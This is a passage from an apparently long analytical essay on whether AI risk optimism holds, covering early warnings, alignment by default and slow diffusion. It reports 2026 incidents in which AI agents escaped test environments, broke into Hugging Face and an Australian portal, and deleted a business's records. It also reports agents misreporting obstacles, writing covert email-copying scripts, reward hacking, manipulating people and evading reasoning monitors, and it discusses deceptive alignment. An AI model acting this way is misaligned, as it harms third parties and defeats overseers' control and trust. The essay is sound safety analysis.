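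People who are confident of getting warnings may also be too reassured when none have come. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new system has a dangerous hidden aim, and that harmless systems never show signs of one. If 90% of dangerous systems would have shown signs by now, a clean record cuts the chance to about 1%. If only 30% would have, it cuts the chance to about 7%. So two developers with the same clean record could reasonably disagree about whether to release the system, just because they disagree about how often dangerous systems show early signs.

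### Too weak to be dangerous, or able to hide it

Pessimists argue that useful warnings will be rare, because they can only come from a system that is capable enough to attempt something seriously harmful but not shrewd enough to wait until it can succeed. When weaker systems do damage, people put it down to ordinary bugs, as they do when a self-driving car crashes. Stronger systems can predict that a failed attempt would get them retrained or shut down, so they wait. If AI moves quickly from the weaker stage to the stronger one, there may be few or no useful warnings in between.

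Optimists reply that systems that are dangerous but bad at hiding it will be common, because causing harm and concealing it take different skills. Many criminals are capable of stealing but careless enough to get caught. An AI might be very good at finding weaknesses in software but poor at judging who is watching. Developers also run many copies of a model, and one careless copy can expose the others.

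The Hugging Face intrusion strongly supports this reply. Language models usually write out their reasoning before they act. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes agents that wrote, while attacking another company, that their actions were probably unauthorised. Other agents refused to take part. These systems were clearly dangerous, and they left an extensive record of what they had done.

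But the agents were trying to pass an exam. They had no long-term aim worth hiding for months, so their openness is weak evidence of how a system with such an aim would behave. The reply shows that people will very likely get some warnings, but not that they will get one for every kind of danger. They are least likely to get one for patient deception.

Failures may also be getting easier to hide. Models can increasingly recognise when they are being tested, although OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test results still tended to behave better in real use. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that monitoring the written reasoning of its newest models has become less reliable.

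### The signs before the Hugging Face intrusion

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Agents that got stuck on very hard tasks found ways out of their closed environment, left one another messages, and searched other companies' systems for answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and OpenAI's account describe several earlier warning signs.

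| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handle the July outage don't know about the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity causes an outage | Security staff close the route they know about, and evaluations resume |
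| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI doesn't notice, and Hugging Face stops the attack |
| 19–20 July | An alert flags unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI begins stopping the evaluations and links them to the attack |

OpenAI's staff and tools noticed many signs, but about seven weeks passed between the first one and the decision to stop. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI made the connection almost by chance. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

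OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The instructions and controls used in ChatGPT could reduce the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These results may overstate how well the safeguards work, because OpenAI by then knew what behaviour to look for, but they suggest that ordinary precautions would have helped a lot.

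Some of the training had also encouraged the behaviour. Axios notes that models sometimes earned rewards after working around broken or missing tools in unintended ways. A developer that sees only the rising scores will mistake this for progress.

The company then locked away the model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release. It now requires monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or evaluation. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That is a good rule because it reverses the default that failed in June, when the evaluation continued unless someone found a reason to stop it.

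Outsiders know less about the missed signs than about the attack. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reported, so their 91-page analysis doesn't cover the decisions of May and June. OpenAI has added new safeguards, but a weakly sourced report suggests that it has also weakened its oversight. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, reports that in August OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for monitoring catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups.

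### Failures that took longer to find, and one that OpenAI caught early

On 19 June, three weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI and the agency found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. The agent wasn't taking a hacking test, and an alert that day would have given good warning of what agents might do during one.

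No such alert came. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI had logged the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, after looking back through billions of runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed the agency at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the message the next afternoon, took the portal offline on 15 September, and rated the impact as low. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

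Anthropic disclosed four breaches between July and September. In each, people had mistakenly connected an evaluation to the internet, so a model meant to attack a fictional target could reach real ones. Hindustan Times reports that one model downloaded data and deleted records at a real business whose name resembled its target's, while another broke into unrelated accounts before stopping. Anthropic's first disclosure covered evaluations dating back to April, so some of these breaches may have gone undisclosed for three months. Axios adds that Meta also reported real intrusions by its models in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. One public failure seems to have prompted several companies to look for others, roughly as the early-warning premise predicts.

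OpenAI caught the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra before release. Sunil (2026), in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*, reported that internal testing raised doubts about the model's safety and alignment. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised task or at telling users what work it had done. This is the year's best example for optimists, because a test revealed the problem without harm to outsiders, and OpenAI responded by giving up a product it had planned to sell.

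GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", in which a model hides or misdescribes whatever stopped it from finishing a task. OpenAI had held back the earlier model partly because of a similar fault. The section doesn't show that blocker deception is common, but it does show that OpenAI still has to test for it.

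Fixing one fault may also have caused another. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

### How markets and governments responded

Investors kept putting money into OpenAI and Anthropic after the incidents. In November, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, although it had postponed its stock-market listing until 2027. Anthropic went public that same week. Investors may still have taken the incidents into account, since both companies might have been worth more without them, but neither company lost so much funding that it had to change course.

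Some third parties protected themselves instead. Around the start of December, the messaging app Signal blocked screenshots after Meta's agent, Muse, read an employee's private messages, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. Signal's president called the remedy incomplete. It also puts the burden of the failure on Signal, while the market version of optimism depends on Meta bearing it.

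Courts could shift the cost of such failures back to developers. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the Hugging Face attack, which the state called entirely foreseeable. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 41 Hugging Face servers on which the agents ran code as one violation, the penalty would be about $100,000. Even a million violations would cost OpenAI $2.5 billion, or 0.2% of its valuation. The state also wants an order requiring OpenAI to monitor its models and test them in secure environments, which could matter much more than the penalty.

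Politicians reacted within days, but binding rules are taking longer. In July, Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory independent testing and mandatory disclosure of security incidents (The National, 2026). In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called it reckless to have continued testing after OpenAI detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). The leaders of Finland and Norway proposed an international ban on releasing systems that fail tests of safety and control. Australia plans a dedicated AI safety law for 2027. The White House accord that six leading AI companies signed in September is voluntary, so no court can enforce it.

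People can also draw opposite lessons from a visible failure. The early-warning premise assumes that they will act on a warning, but they first have to agree on what it was a warning of. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, describes the intrusion as the kind of warning that safety advocates had long worried about. Many of them fear that freely downloadable models, thought to be three to six months behind, will soon be able to do the same. Yet within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, many companies had signed a letter urging the US government not to ban such models, and dozens had formed an alliance to build defensive tools with them. Their argument was reasonable, because Hugging Face had ended the attack with help from a freely downloadable Chinese model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

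### Whether people heeded the warnings

An optimist can describe 2026 as a success, in which warnings from weak systems led companies to act. Every known failure was survivable. OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion a "warning shot", paused training at considerable cost and shelved a finished model. Anthropic says it delayed the pretraining of a recent model to strengthen safety. Both companies published details that embarrassed them.

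The same events also support a pessimistic reading. OpenAI saw warning signs for weeks but stopped only after its agents had attacked another company and OpenAI's own internal systems. It took almost twelve weeks to tell the Australian government about a breach. The pauses ended, and a more capable Astra was on sale less than two months after OpenAI shelved the previous one. Christiano wants developers to slow down now so that they have the security and governance to slow down more when it matters, but no leading company has slowed down that much.

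Some of the people building the models share his concern. Portfolio's *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026) relays a report, based on more than two dozen mostly anonymous sources, that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are arguing over whether to release their next models and even whether to train new ones. Portfolio points out that the report includes no measurements of whether control is falling behind, so outsiders can't easily judge how seriously to take the worries. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements may slow releases.

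Incident counts are not reliable enough to help settle the matter. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the month to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. But the Centre tracks reported incidents, which rise when journalists and companies start looking for them, and August was too early for most of the repairs to have had any effect. In mid-November, Mowshowitz noted another weekly rise in cyber incidents.

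The pessimists have the better case on whether people will act on warnings. Early failures did prompt responses, several of them well designed, but most came after outsiders had been harmed, and most came from the companies themselves, which can reverse them. The year's events support the optimists' view that warnings will come, but only for failures that nobody was trying hard to hide. There may also be failures that developers haven't found, since OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only by going back through its old records.

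That breach also shows how much the three kinds of optimism depend on one another. The Australian agency noticed nothing for 83 days, so neither its officials nor the public could respond until OpenAI found and reported the breach. If a developer misses a failure or keeps quiet about it, customers, insurers and governments usually can't correct it. Hugging Face was an exception because it caught the intruders itself.

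Outside testers are another possible solution. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI tried to manipulate people to achieve a goal, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. OpenAI has since accepted evaluators who work partly inside the company, an arrangement Mowshowitz calls only "somewhat embedded". Such evaluators could make optimism about regulators much less dependent on optimism about developers, if they see the failures for themselves and can report them without the company's permission.

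## Alignment from human data and whether future systems will resemble language models

People need early warnings much less if ordinary training produces well-behaved systems from the start, which is called alignment by default. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth, the critic of trial and error, gave this about a 10% chance, assuming that deep learning continued on the path it was then on. He added that it might still be more likely to work than many more elaborate proposals. Garriga-Alonso, Belrose and Pope are far more confident that it will work.

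Some people use "alignment by default" to mean something else. *Nicholas Decker In Hell* quotes the economics blogger Nicholas Decker, who expects alignment "to happen by default" because engineers will patch each fault as it appears, as they do with aircraft. This is the argument from learning from mistakes, so a reader who also counted it as support for alignment by default would count one reason twice.

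### From human text to a helpful character

Belrose and Pope's 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* and Garriga-Alonso's *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* overlap enough to combine into one argument:

1. Pretraining on human text gives a model human concepts, including a good grasp of right and wrong.
2. Later training uses that grasp to bring out a helpful and honest character, which the model tends to keep.
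3. Developers can read and adjust every number in the network, so they can correct a model far more precisely than anyone can correct a person.
4. Each well-behaved generation of AI helps people control the next.

Belrose and Pope argue that human values can't be very complicated, since nearly everyone in a society understands them and children learn them within a few years. Few critics deny that a model can learn them too. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher who disagrees with much of their essay, grants in the comments on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that AI should have little trouble imitating human value judgements.

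But a model could know what people value without caring about it, just as a con artist may understand honesty perfectly well. The argument therefore also needs a reason to expect the model to care, and Marks uses a thumbs-up button to show why this is hard to establish. Suppose a model knows that human raters press the button when they like an answer, and suppose that throughout training they press it exactly when they are happy. A model that cares about the button would then earn the same score as one that cares about the people. Both aims seem about equally simple to Marks, so he doesn't think it is obvious which one training would produce.

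Garriga-Alonso draws on his experience with current models, which he finds nice and a little naive, like the world's smartest 12-year-old. He says it is very hard to make them dishonest or evil with instructions alone, and concludes that training easily pushes models into a "good attractor", a state they tend to return to after small disturbances.

The claim about precise correction rests on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training. It calculates which small change to each of the network's numbers would improve the score, then makes all the changes at once. Parents and employers can't adjust a human brain this way. Belrose and Pope infer that a secret plan to kill people wouldn't last, because gradient descent would take apart the circuits behind it and reuse them for something that raised the score.

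In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Nate Soares objects that having the numbers inside a network is very different from understanding them. He is right, but gradient descent works even when nobody understands the network. The bigger problem is that gradient descent removes a secret plan only if the plan lowers the model's score. A model that works hard because it is waiting for a better opportunity may score as well as an honest one, so gradient descent would have little to correct.

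Greenblatt accepts that each generation of models could help with the next if it can give its successor good aims. But he points out that developers might only manage to monitor each model well enough to get useful work from it without letting it cause a disaster. Monitoring would work for several generations and then fail if every model smarter than people only pretends to be aligned, and turns on them once its tasks are too hard for them to check.

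### Which similarities the argument needs

Nearly all the evidence for these premises comes from language models, so how well it applies to later systems depends on how closely they resemble language models. The similarity premise has four parts, and a future system could satisfy only some of them.

| What stays the same | What that means | What optimists lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Developers build the network much as they do now, and it stops learning when training ends | Little, unless the new design keeps learning after its tests |
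| Source of knowledge | The system learns about the world mostly from human text | The grasp of right and wrong, and so the basis for a helpful character |
| Training signal | Predicting human text does most to shape behaviour, and grades adjust it | Confidence that the helpful character survives |
| Readable reasoning | The system works through problems in words that people can follow | Much of the evidence against hidden aims |

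The argument assumes that future systems will learn from human text, with something like the present balance between training on prediction and training on grades. It could still hold for a new architecture if the network learned from the same text and grades. A system could also be aligned without reasoning in readable words, but people would find it much harder to tell whether it was.

Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, explicitly assumes that developers will train transformative AI with human feedback on a wide range of tasks, much as they trained GPT-4, because that method is flexible. Belrose, by contrast, denies in a comment on Byrnes's essay that the argument depends on future AI being anything like a language model. She thinks it holds as long as developers align the system with "white-box optimization", which means adjusting its parameters directly.

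Belrose is right about precise correction, since gradient descent works on many kinds of network. But gradient descent moves a system towards whatever earns a high score, so it helps only if the right things score highly. A model pretrained on human text already has a concept of honesty that further training can reinforce. A system that had learned only by playing in simulated worlds might lack one. Belrose's broader version therefore still supports expecting control, but it loses much of the reason to expect good aims by default.

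### If another kind of system replaces language models

Byrnes asks Belrose and Pope to agree in advance to disavow their essay if developers train the most powerful future AI in a meaningfully different way from today's language models. He wants them to concede only that they would then need a new argument, not that such AI would be hard to control. If future AI is trained like today's language models, many of their optimistic claims seem plausible to him, as do many pessimistic ones.

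The alternative he has in mind is an AI that learns roughly as he believes the brain does. One part would build a model of the world from experience. Another would learn to estimate how well things were going, and the system would choose actions that it predicted would raise that estimate.

After pretraining, a language model writes what it expects a person to write, whether or not it wants anything. People can't imitate one another so directly, because seeing someone move an arm doesn't show them which signals their brain must send to move their own. According to Byrnes, people imitate others because they want to. A brain-like AI might therefore understand human kindness in detail and have no inclination to copy it.

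It would also keep learning. When someone thinks about a hard scientific question for ten minutes, their brain changes slightly, and the changes from the first five minutes help with the next five. A language model's weights stay fixed while it works on an answer. This difference matters because Belrose and Pope expect developers to run many experiments on an AI and reset its memory each time. Byrnes replies that an AI that learns anything afterwards, even from the morning newspaper, is no longer quite the system they tested.

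Belrose answers that developers can watch the AI learn in many environments and restore an earlier version whenever they like. This works for short periods. But if developers test an AI for one month and customers use it for a year, then for most of that year it will have been learning for longer than any tested copy. Restoring the original every month would solve this problem, but it would also erase whatever the AI had learned on the job.

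In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes adds a worry about how developers will specify rewards. They can describe good behaviour to a language model in ordinary language, but he expects them to write the reward for a brain-like AI in computer code. The code has to define honesty, for example, in terms of things a computer can measure, and a system may find ways to satisfy the definition without being honest. He therefore expects old alignment failures to return, and he doubts that using some AIs to supervise others would help much.

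Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, also believes that language models won't reach human-level intelligence. If he is right, superintelligence may be further away, but the good behaviour of language models is poor evidence about how the systems that eventually reach it will behave. So an optimist who relies on LeCun for long timelines can't also rely heavily on Garriga-Alonso for alignment.

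*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* takes this reasoning further. It agrees with optimists that language models contain no hidden plotter, but treats this as evidence that they can't become AGI. That conclusion is harder to accept now that language models can finish tasks that take a person a work week. The strongest AI systems are still language models, and nothing has yet come close to replacing them. Another kind of system could still do so, but optimists already have to deal with changes in language models themselves.

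### If grades come to outweigh human text

Developers increasingly train models on huge numbers of tasks that a computer grades, such as writing code that has to pass tests. An example with invented numbers shows why the amount of this training matters. Suppose pretraining leaves a model 100 times as inclined to do honest work as to do whatever the grader rewards. But the grader makes mistakes that give the second behaviour a small advantage, so each round of training multiplies the odds of that behaviour by 1.02.

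After 50 rounds, the odds in favour of pleasing the grader are still only about 2.7 to 100. After 500, they are about 200 to 1. If developers cut the advantage from 2% to 0.2%, 500 rounds shift the odds only about as much as 50 did before. So if developers do ten times as much of this training, they need graders that are about ten times as hard to fool. In real training, developers also train models to be honest, which counteracts this effect.

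Optimists can point to experiments in which such training went well. Garriga-Alonso describes one from 2025 by Cundy and Gleave, who built a simple lie detector that reads a model's internal activity and used it to help decide the model's rewards. Lies fell from 25% to 5%, even though the model could have learned to lie in ways that the detector missed, especially since they never updated the detector during training. That is a good result for precise correction, but 5% is still a lot for a system that people are supposed to trust.

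Researchers have also tested how far bad behaviour spreads. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, describes how Owain Evans and colleagues trained a previously well-behaved model to write insecure code. The model became generally immoral. It suggested that a bored user try random expired medicines, proposed theft and violence as ways to make money, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In a follow-up, researchers trained a model to use 19th-century names for birds, and it began to express 19th-century opinions about women.

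One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to write as many different characters, and later training changes which one it adopts. Someone who slips security holes into other people's code probably behaves badly in other ways, so a model trained to do this takes on the rest of the character too. Garriga-Alonso cites an Anthropic result that fits this explanation. When researchers told a model that cheating on its tasks was acceptable, learning to cheat caused less misalignment elsewhere, presumably because cheating no longer suggested a bad character.

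Yudkowsky and some others thought the insecure-code result might be very good news. If a few bad examples can make a model bad in general, a few good ones might make it good in general, and developers wouldn't have to teach it every good thing separately. But the same result suggests that a model's character may be easy to corrupt. The bad characters in these experiments were also easy to recognise, whereas a subtly dishonest one might go unnoticed.

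In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic tested something closer to what companies do. They gathered the worst training tasks they could find, many of them faulty or impossible to complete honestly, and trained a version of Claude, called Hacker Opus, on them. Hacker Opus cheated often and inventively, but it did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot and refused to escape onto the internet when urged to.

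Yet the researchers could get Hacker Opus to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. Training had apparently left its usual character in place and added another for graded work. This is better than a model that behaves badly in every setting, but it is not very reassuring, because future AI agents may do much of their most consequential work in pursuit of a score. An agent that designs better AI systems, for example, will usually be trying to improve some test result.

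The behaviour of OpenAI's agents in 2026 also fits this pattern, since they understood what people wanted, as optimists predicted, but did something else. The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026) quotes agents that recognised an attack as outside their intended scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Companies' own tests are consistent with this. Anthropic reduced dramatic misbehaviour such as blackmail to roughly zero in its 2025 audits, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card still had a section on models that misreport why they couldn't finish a task. Garriga-Alonso wrote that every release seemed to reduce cheating on graded tasks, but the events of 2026 favour Christiano's later view that such cheating is increasing.

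In The Korea Times, the economist Daron Acemoglu blames companies for relentlessly training models on narrow measures such as user approval and benchmark scores. He still sees no compelling evidence that AI will escape human control if companies train and monitor it better. He recommends simpler measures and more specialised systems. This may be a good reason for hope, but it isn't an argument for alignment by default, because he wants companies to change how they usually train models.

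### What the good record proves

Optimists can reply that developers will probably keep starting from human text, however much grading they add. An untrained network would almost never write a working program by luck, so it would get almost no rewards to learn from. Training on human text first is the obvious way to get it to the point where grades are useful. This is a strong reply to the idea that human data will disappear, but a weaker one to the worry about the balance between human text and grading, because the model in the invented example also started out strongly inclined to be honest.

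Garriga-Alonso considers the objection that models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He replies that they have also been too weak to hide a plot in their written reasoning, and that nobody had seen a model scheming to take over the world. He questions why they would suddenly start.

Marks had already suggested a reason, which is that training can reward a model for tricking its overseers only once it is clever enough to do it well, and a model can't come to care about the thumbs-up button before it knows the button exists. Both problems could therefore appear quite suddenly as models improve. Garriga-Alonso's reply also depends on people being able to read a model's reasoning, and OpenAI has found this monitoring less reliable with its newest models.

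*Nicholas Decker In Hell* uses a parable to argue against relying on a record of good behavior. Slow and rather stupid demons enslave Decker and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. He learns to behave, flatters them, and produces work that is just good enough. Reassured by his good behavior, the demons decide to make a million copies of him and give the copies superhuman strength.

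Optimists could object that Decker had his own aims before the demons got hold of him, while a model gets all its aims from training. But human text is full of people who resent their masters, and a model that learned its character from that text might have learned some of their resentment. A model can learn many characters from human data, so optimists still need to explain why a good one will last.

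*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* shows how far that character would have to generalize. The essay imagines developers who tell AI agents to prevent a takeover and leave them free to do whatever they like. If the agents wanted only approval, they could replace people with puppets that told them "good job" all day. The agents never had nearly that much power in training, so their obedience would have to carry over to very unfamiliar circumstances. The essay argues that this is at least plausible with today's methods. That view is reasonable, but it supports much less confidence than Belrose and Pope's 1% estimate implies.

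### Whether the argument needs a slow takeoff

The argument from alignment by default depends much less on a slow takeoff than the argument from iterative deployment does, because a system with good aims from the start needs little correction. Belrose has said that superintelligence could arrive less than a year after AGI, on a fairly modest definition of superintelligence. She calls a sudden takeoff absurdly unlikely, but thinks current alignment methods would probably carry over even if one happened.

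A sudden jump in capability would still weaken the part of the argument in which each generation of models helps to control the next, because a model may be unable to judge the work of a vastly more capable successor. Garriga-Alonso also relies on gradual progress for his claim, which Transformer quotes, that developers can survive many failures. But he could drop that claim and still argue that serious failures will be rare.

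The two arguments therefore tend to fail in different circumstances. If a new kind of AI replaced language models, developers could start learning from mistakes again, as long as weak versions came first and progress was slow enough. Alignment by default could still work even if progress were very fast, but only if the AI still got its values from human text and its training didn't spoil them.

Rapid self-improvement might cause both arguments to fail, however, if AIs doing AI research soon replaced language models with something else. Soares expects that research into how networks work will reveal how to build much more capable ones before it reveals how to align them, so people will move on to new designs too early. AIs doing this research much faster might do the same within months. They might also abandon readable reasoning if a model could think faster without words.

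Speed alone has a smaller effect than one might expect. If each year of progress at the old pace carries a 10% chance that developers switch to a fundamentally different method, the chance of a switch over three calendar years at that pace is 27%. If AI research instead runs at double the old pace in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third, those three years contain 14 years of progress at the old pace, and the chance rises to 77%.

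But the switch matters only if it comes before superintelligence. If superintelligence requires ten years of progress at the old pace, the chance that the switch comes first is about 65%, whether that progress takes ten years or two and a half. Faster research brings both events forward, so it raises the chance that the switch comes first only if AIs doing research try new methods more readily than people do, or are better at finding them. They might instead try new methods less readily, since people at Anthropic and OpenAI still supply most of the important ideas and AI does best at improving something it can test.

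Speed does reduce the time people have to adapt after a switch, but Greenblatt hopes that AI could do most of that work. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, he imagines that safety might require the equivalent of the 300 best researchers working for 500 years. A large number of AI researchers could in principle do that quickly, and he is somewhat optimistic if people can also delay the most dangerous systems by one to three years at a critical point. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, objects that other AIs would improve AI capabilities just as quickly, so the race between safety and capabilities might be as close as before.

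Christiano is less hopeful about a fast takeoff. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that in a rapid intelligence explosion, developers would quite likely at some point lose control of the systems they were producing. Christiano doesn't attribute this loss of control to a new kind of AI, so fast self-improvement might also undermine alignment in systems that still resemble language models, for example by adding much more automatically graded training.

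Even with a moderate link of this kind, the two arguments together offer more reassurance than either does alone. Suppose fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, and learning from mistakes fails 30% of the time in a slow takeoff and 80% in a fast one, while alignment by default fails 30% of the time in a slow takeoff and 50% in a fast one. If only takeoff speed connected them, both would fail 24.5% of the time, compared with 22% if they were fully independent. If alignment by default instead failed 10% of the time in a slow takeoff and 70% in a fast one, its overall failure rate would still be 40%, but both would fail 29.5% of the time.

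## Slow diffusion and AI as normal technology

Fast self-improvement might undermine both alignment by default and trial and error, so optimists would benefit from an argument that holds even if AI research speeds up enormously. Slow diffusion is the obvious candidate. Narayanan and Kapoor set out this argument in an April 2025 essay. They expect AI's effects to take decades, even though they think it may eventually automate most intellectual work.

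### From a new method to a changed economy

In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan divides this process into four stages, using software as his example. Researchers improve the models. Companies turn the models into products, such as coding agents. Programmers try the products and gradually learn to use them well. Finally, the whole industry reorganises. Narayanan thinks this last stage takes decades and has barely started, even though programmers took up AI earlier than most people. He guesses that firms might one day make their own software, tailored to each team, instead of buying programs designed for millions of customers.

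Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for a World Bank conference, lists what limits the speed of each stage.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect others |
| Products | Coding agents | A system may do a task impressively but not reliably |
| Early use | People making simple programs with AI | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
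| Adaptation | Software tailored to each team | Firms, laws and habits have to change |

*Lab vs. Life*, a critical reading of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, quotes their example of a tool that the company Epic built to predict sepsis in hospital patients. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. After failures like this, hospitals have good reason to test the next tool slowly.

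Adaptation is slower still. Factories once ran on a single large steam engine, which drove all the machines through belts and gears. When electricity arrived, owners tried replacing only the engine, but this didn't work. The benefit came from sending power wherever it was needed, which let owners rearrange the whole factory around an assembly line. According to Narayanan, that took 40 years, partly because firms also had to change how they trained and hired workers, and legislators had to write new labour laws.

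An example with invented numbers shows why he and Kapoor care so little about the speed of AI research. Suppose the four stages take 2, 3, 5 and 30 years, or 40 in total. If AI research became infinitely fast, the first stage would disappear, but the total would still be 38 years. If AI instead made adaptation ten times as fast, the total would fall to 13. So their argument holds for almost any speed of research, but not if AI greatly speeds up adaptation.

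### Two cases that share a premise

Narayanan and Kapoor's economic case is that better AI won't remove the barriers to diffusion. Their safety case is that people can control even unaligned AI by placing external limits on what it can do. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that the two sets of arguments "don't overlap much", so a reader can consistently accept one and reject the other.

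But in the same passage they say that the arguments are separate only once a reader accepts a few basic premises, notably that superintelligence is impossible or that the idea makes no sense. Both arguments need a premise like this, because a superintelligence might work out how to reorganise a firm much faster than its managers could, and might also find ways around the limits people had placed on it.

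The guide warns that if its view is wrong, it is more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. We would expect this of arguments that share a premise. Suppose each of two arguments has a 30% chance of failing. Both would fail 9% of the time if the failures were independent, and 18% of the time with the invented numbers used earlier for safeguards that share a premise.

Some readers accept only the economic case, including the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but denies that AI is normal in the sense that matters. This position is coherent, and it means that slow economic change is not automatically evidence of safety.

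### Whether the argument survives a fast takeoff

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that their argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up" (quoted in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027). They add in their guide that the argument is "not specific to large language models". Yet they also "reject 'fast takeoff' scenarios", and they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement.

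These statements are compatible if faster research would leave the other three stages as slow as before. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this because the main obstacles lie outside the AI. Even with a better-designed model, a hospital still has to rewrite its rules and retrain its staff. But in the footnote they in effect concede that self-improvement might produce an AI that could get past such obstacles.

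Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar concession in November 2025 in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with the AI 2027 team published in Asterisk. It defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do nearly everything they do faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful".

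This concedes less than it seems to, because they regard AGI as a property of a system and its environment together. A very capable model that nobody had managed to put to use wouldn't count as AGI. The condition therefore already includes fairly quick deployment, and a theory of slow deployment would of course fail if deployment were quick.

Narayanan gave a more informative condition in the keynote, saying that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity, perhaps caused by recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. But AI 2027 predicts rapid progress without any discontinuity. Adaptation could also speed up continuously, taking thirty years for one generation of AI, ten for the next and three for the one after. Someone waiting for a sudden break might then trust the framework for too long.

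The argument therefore doesn't depend on how quickly or smoothly AI methods improve, as long as people still have to reorganise their work around the results. It does assume that no takeoff will soon produce AI able to do the reorganising itself. Slow impact is the argument's conclusion, so it can't also be evidence for it. The argument from iterative deployment sometimes relies on slow impact to make early failures survivable, and in those cases it isn't independent of the diffusion argument.

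The claim that the argument covers every kind of AI needs a similar qualification. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the opposing view that future systems might adapt to each organisation, solve their own deployment problems and learn on the job in ways that existing AI can't. An AI that kept learning, such as the brain-like system Byrnes imagines, might therefore spread through firms much faster than today's language models. So a different kind of AI could weaken the arguments for both alignment by default and slow diffusion.

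### Whether the fastest adopters matter most

The AI Futures Project mainly objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users of AI, when the boldest will determine how fast it spreads. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool needs a decision from its medical director, a contract, technical staff to install it and training for doctors. A doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT just types a question. Because language models are so general and in some ways so similar to people, employees can start using them without waiting for their institution's approval, and sometimes against its rules.

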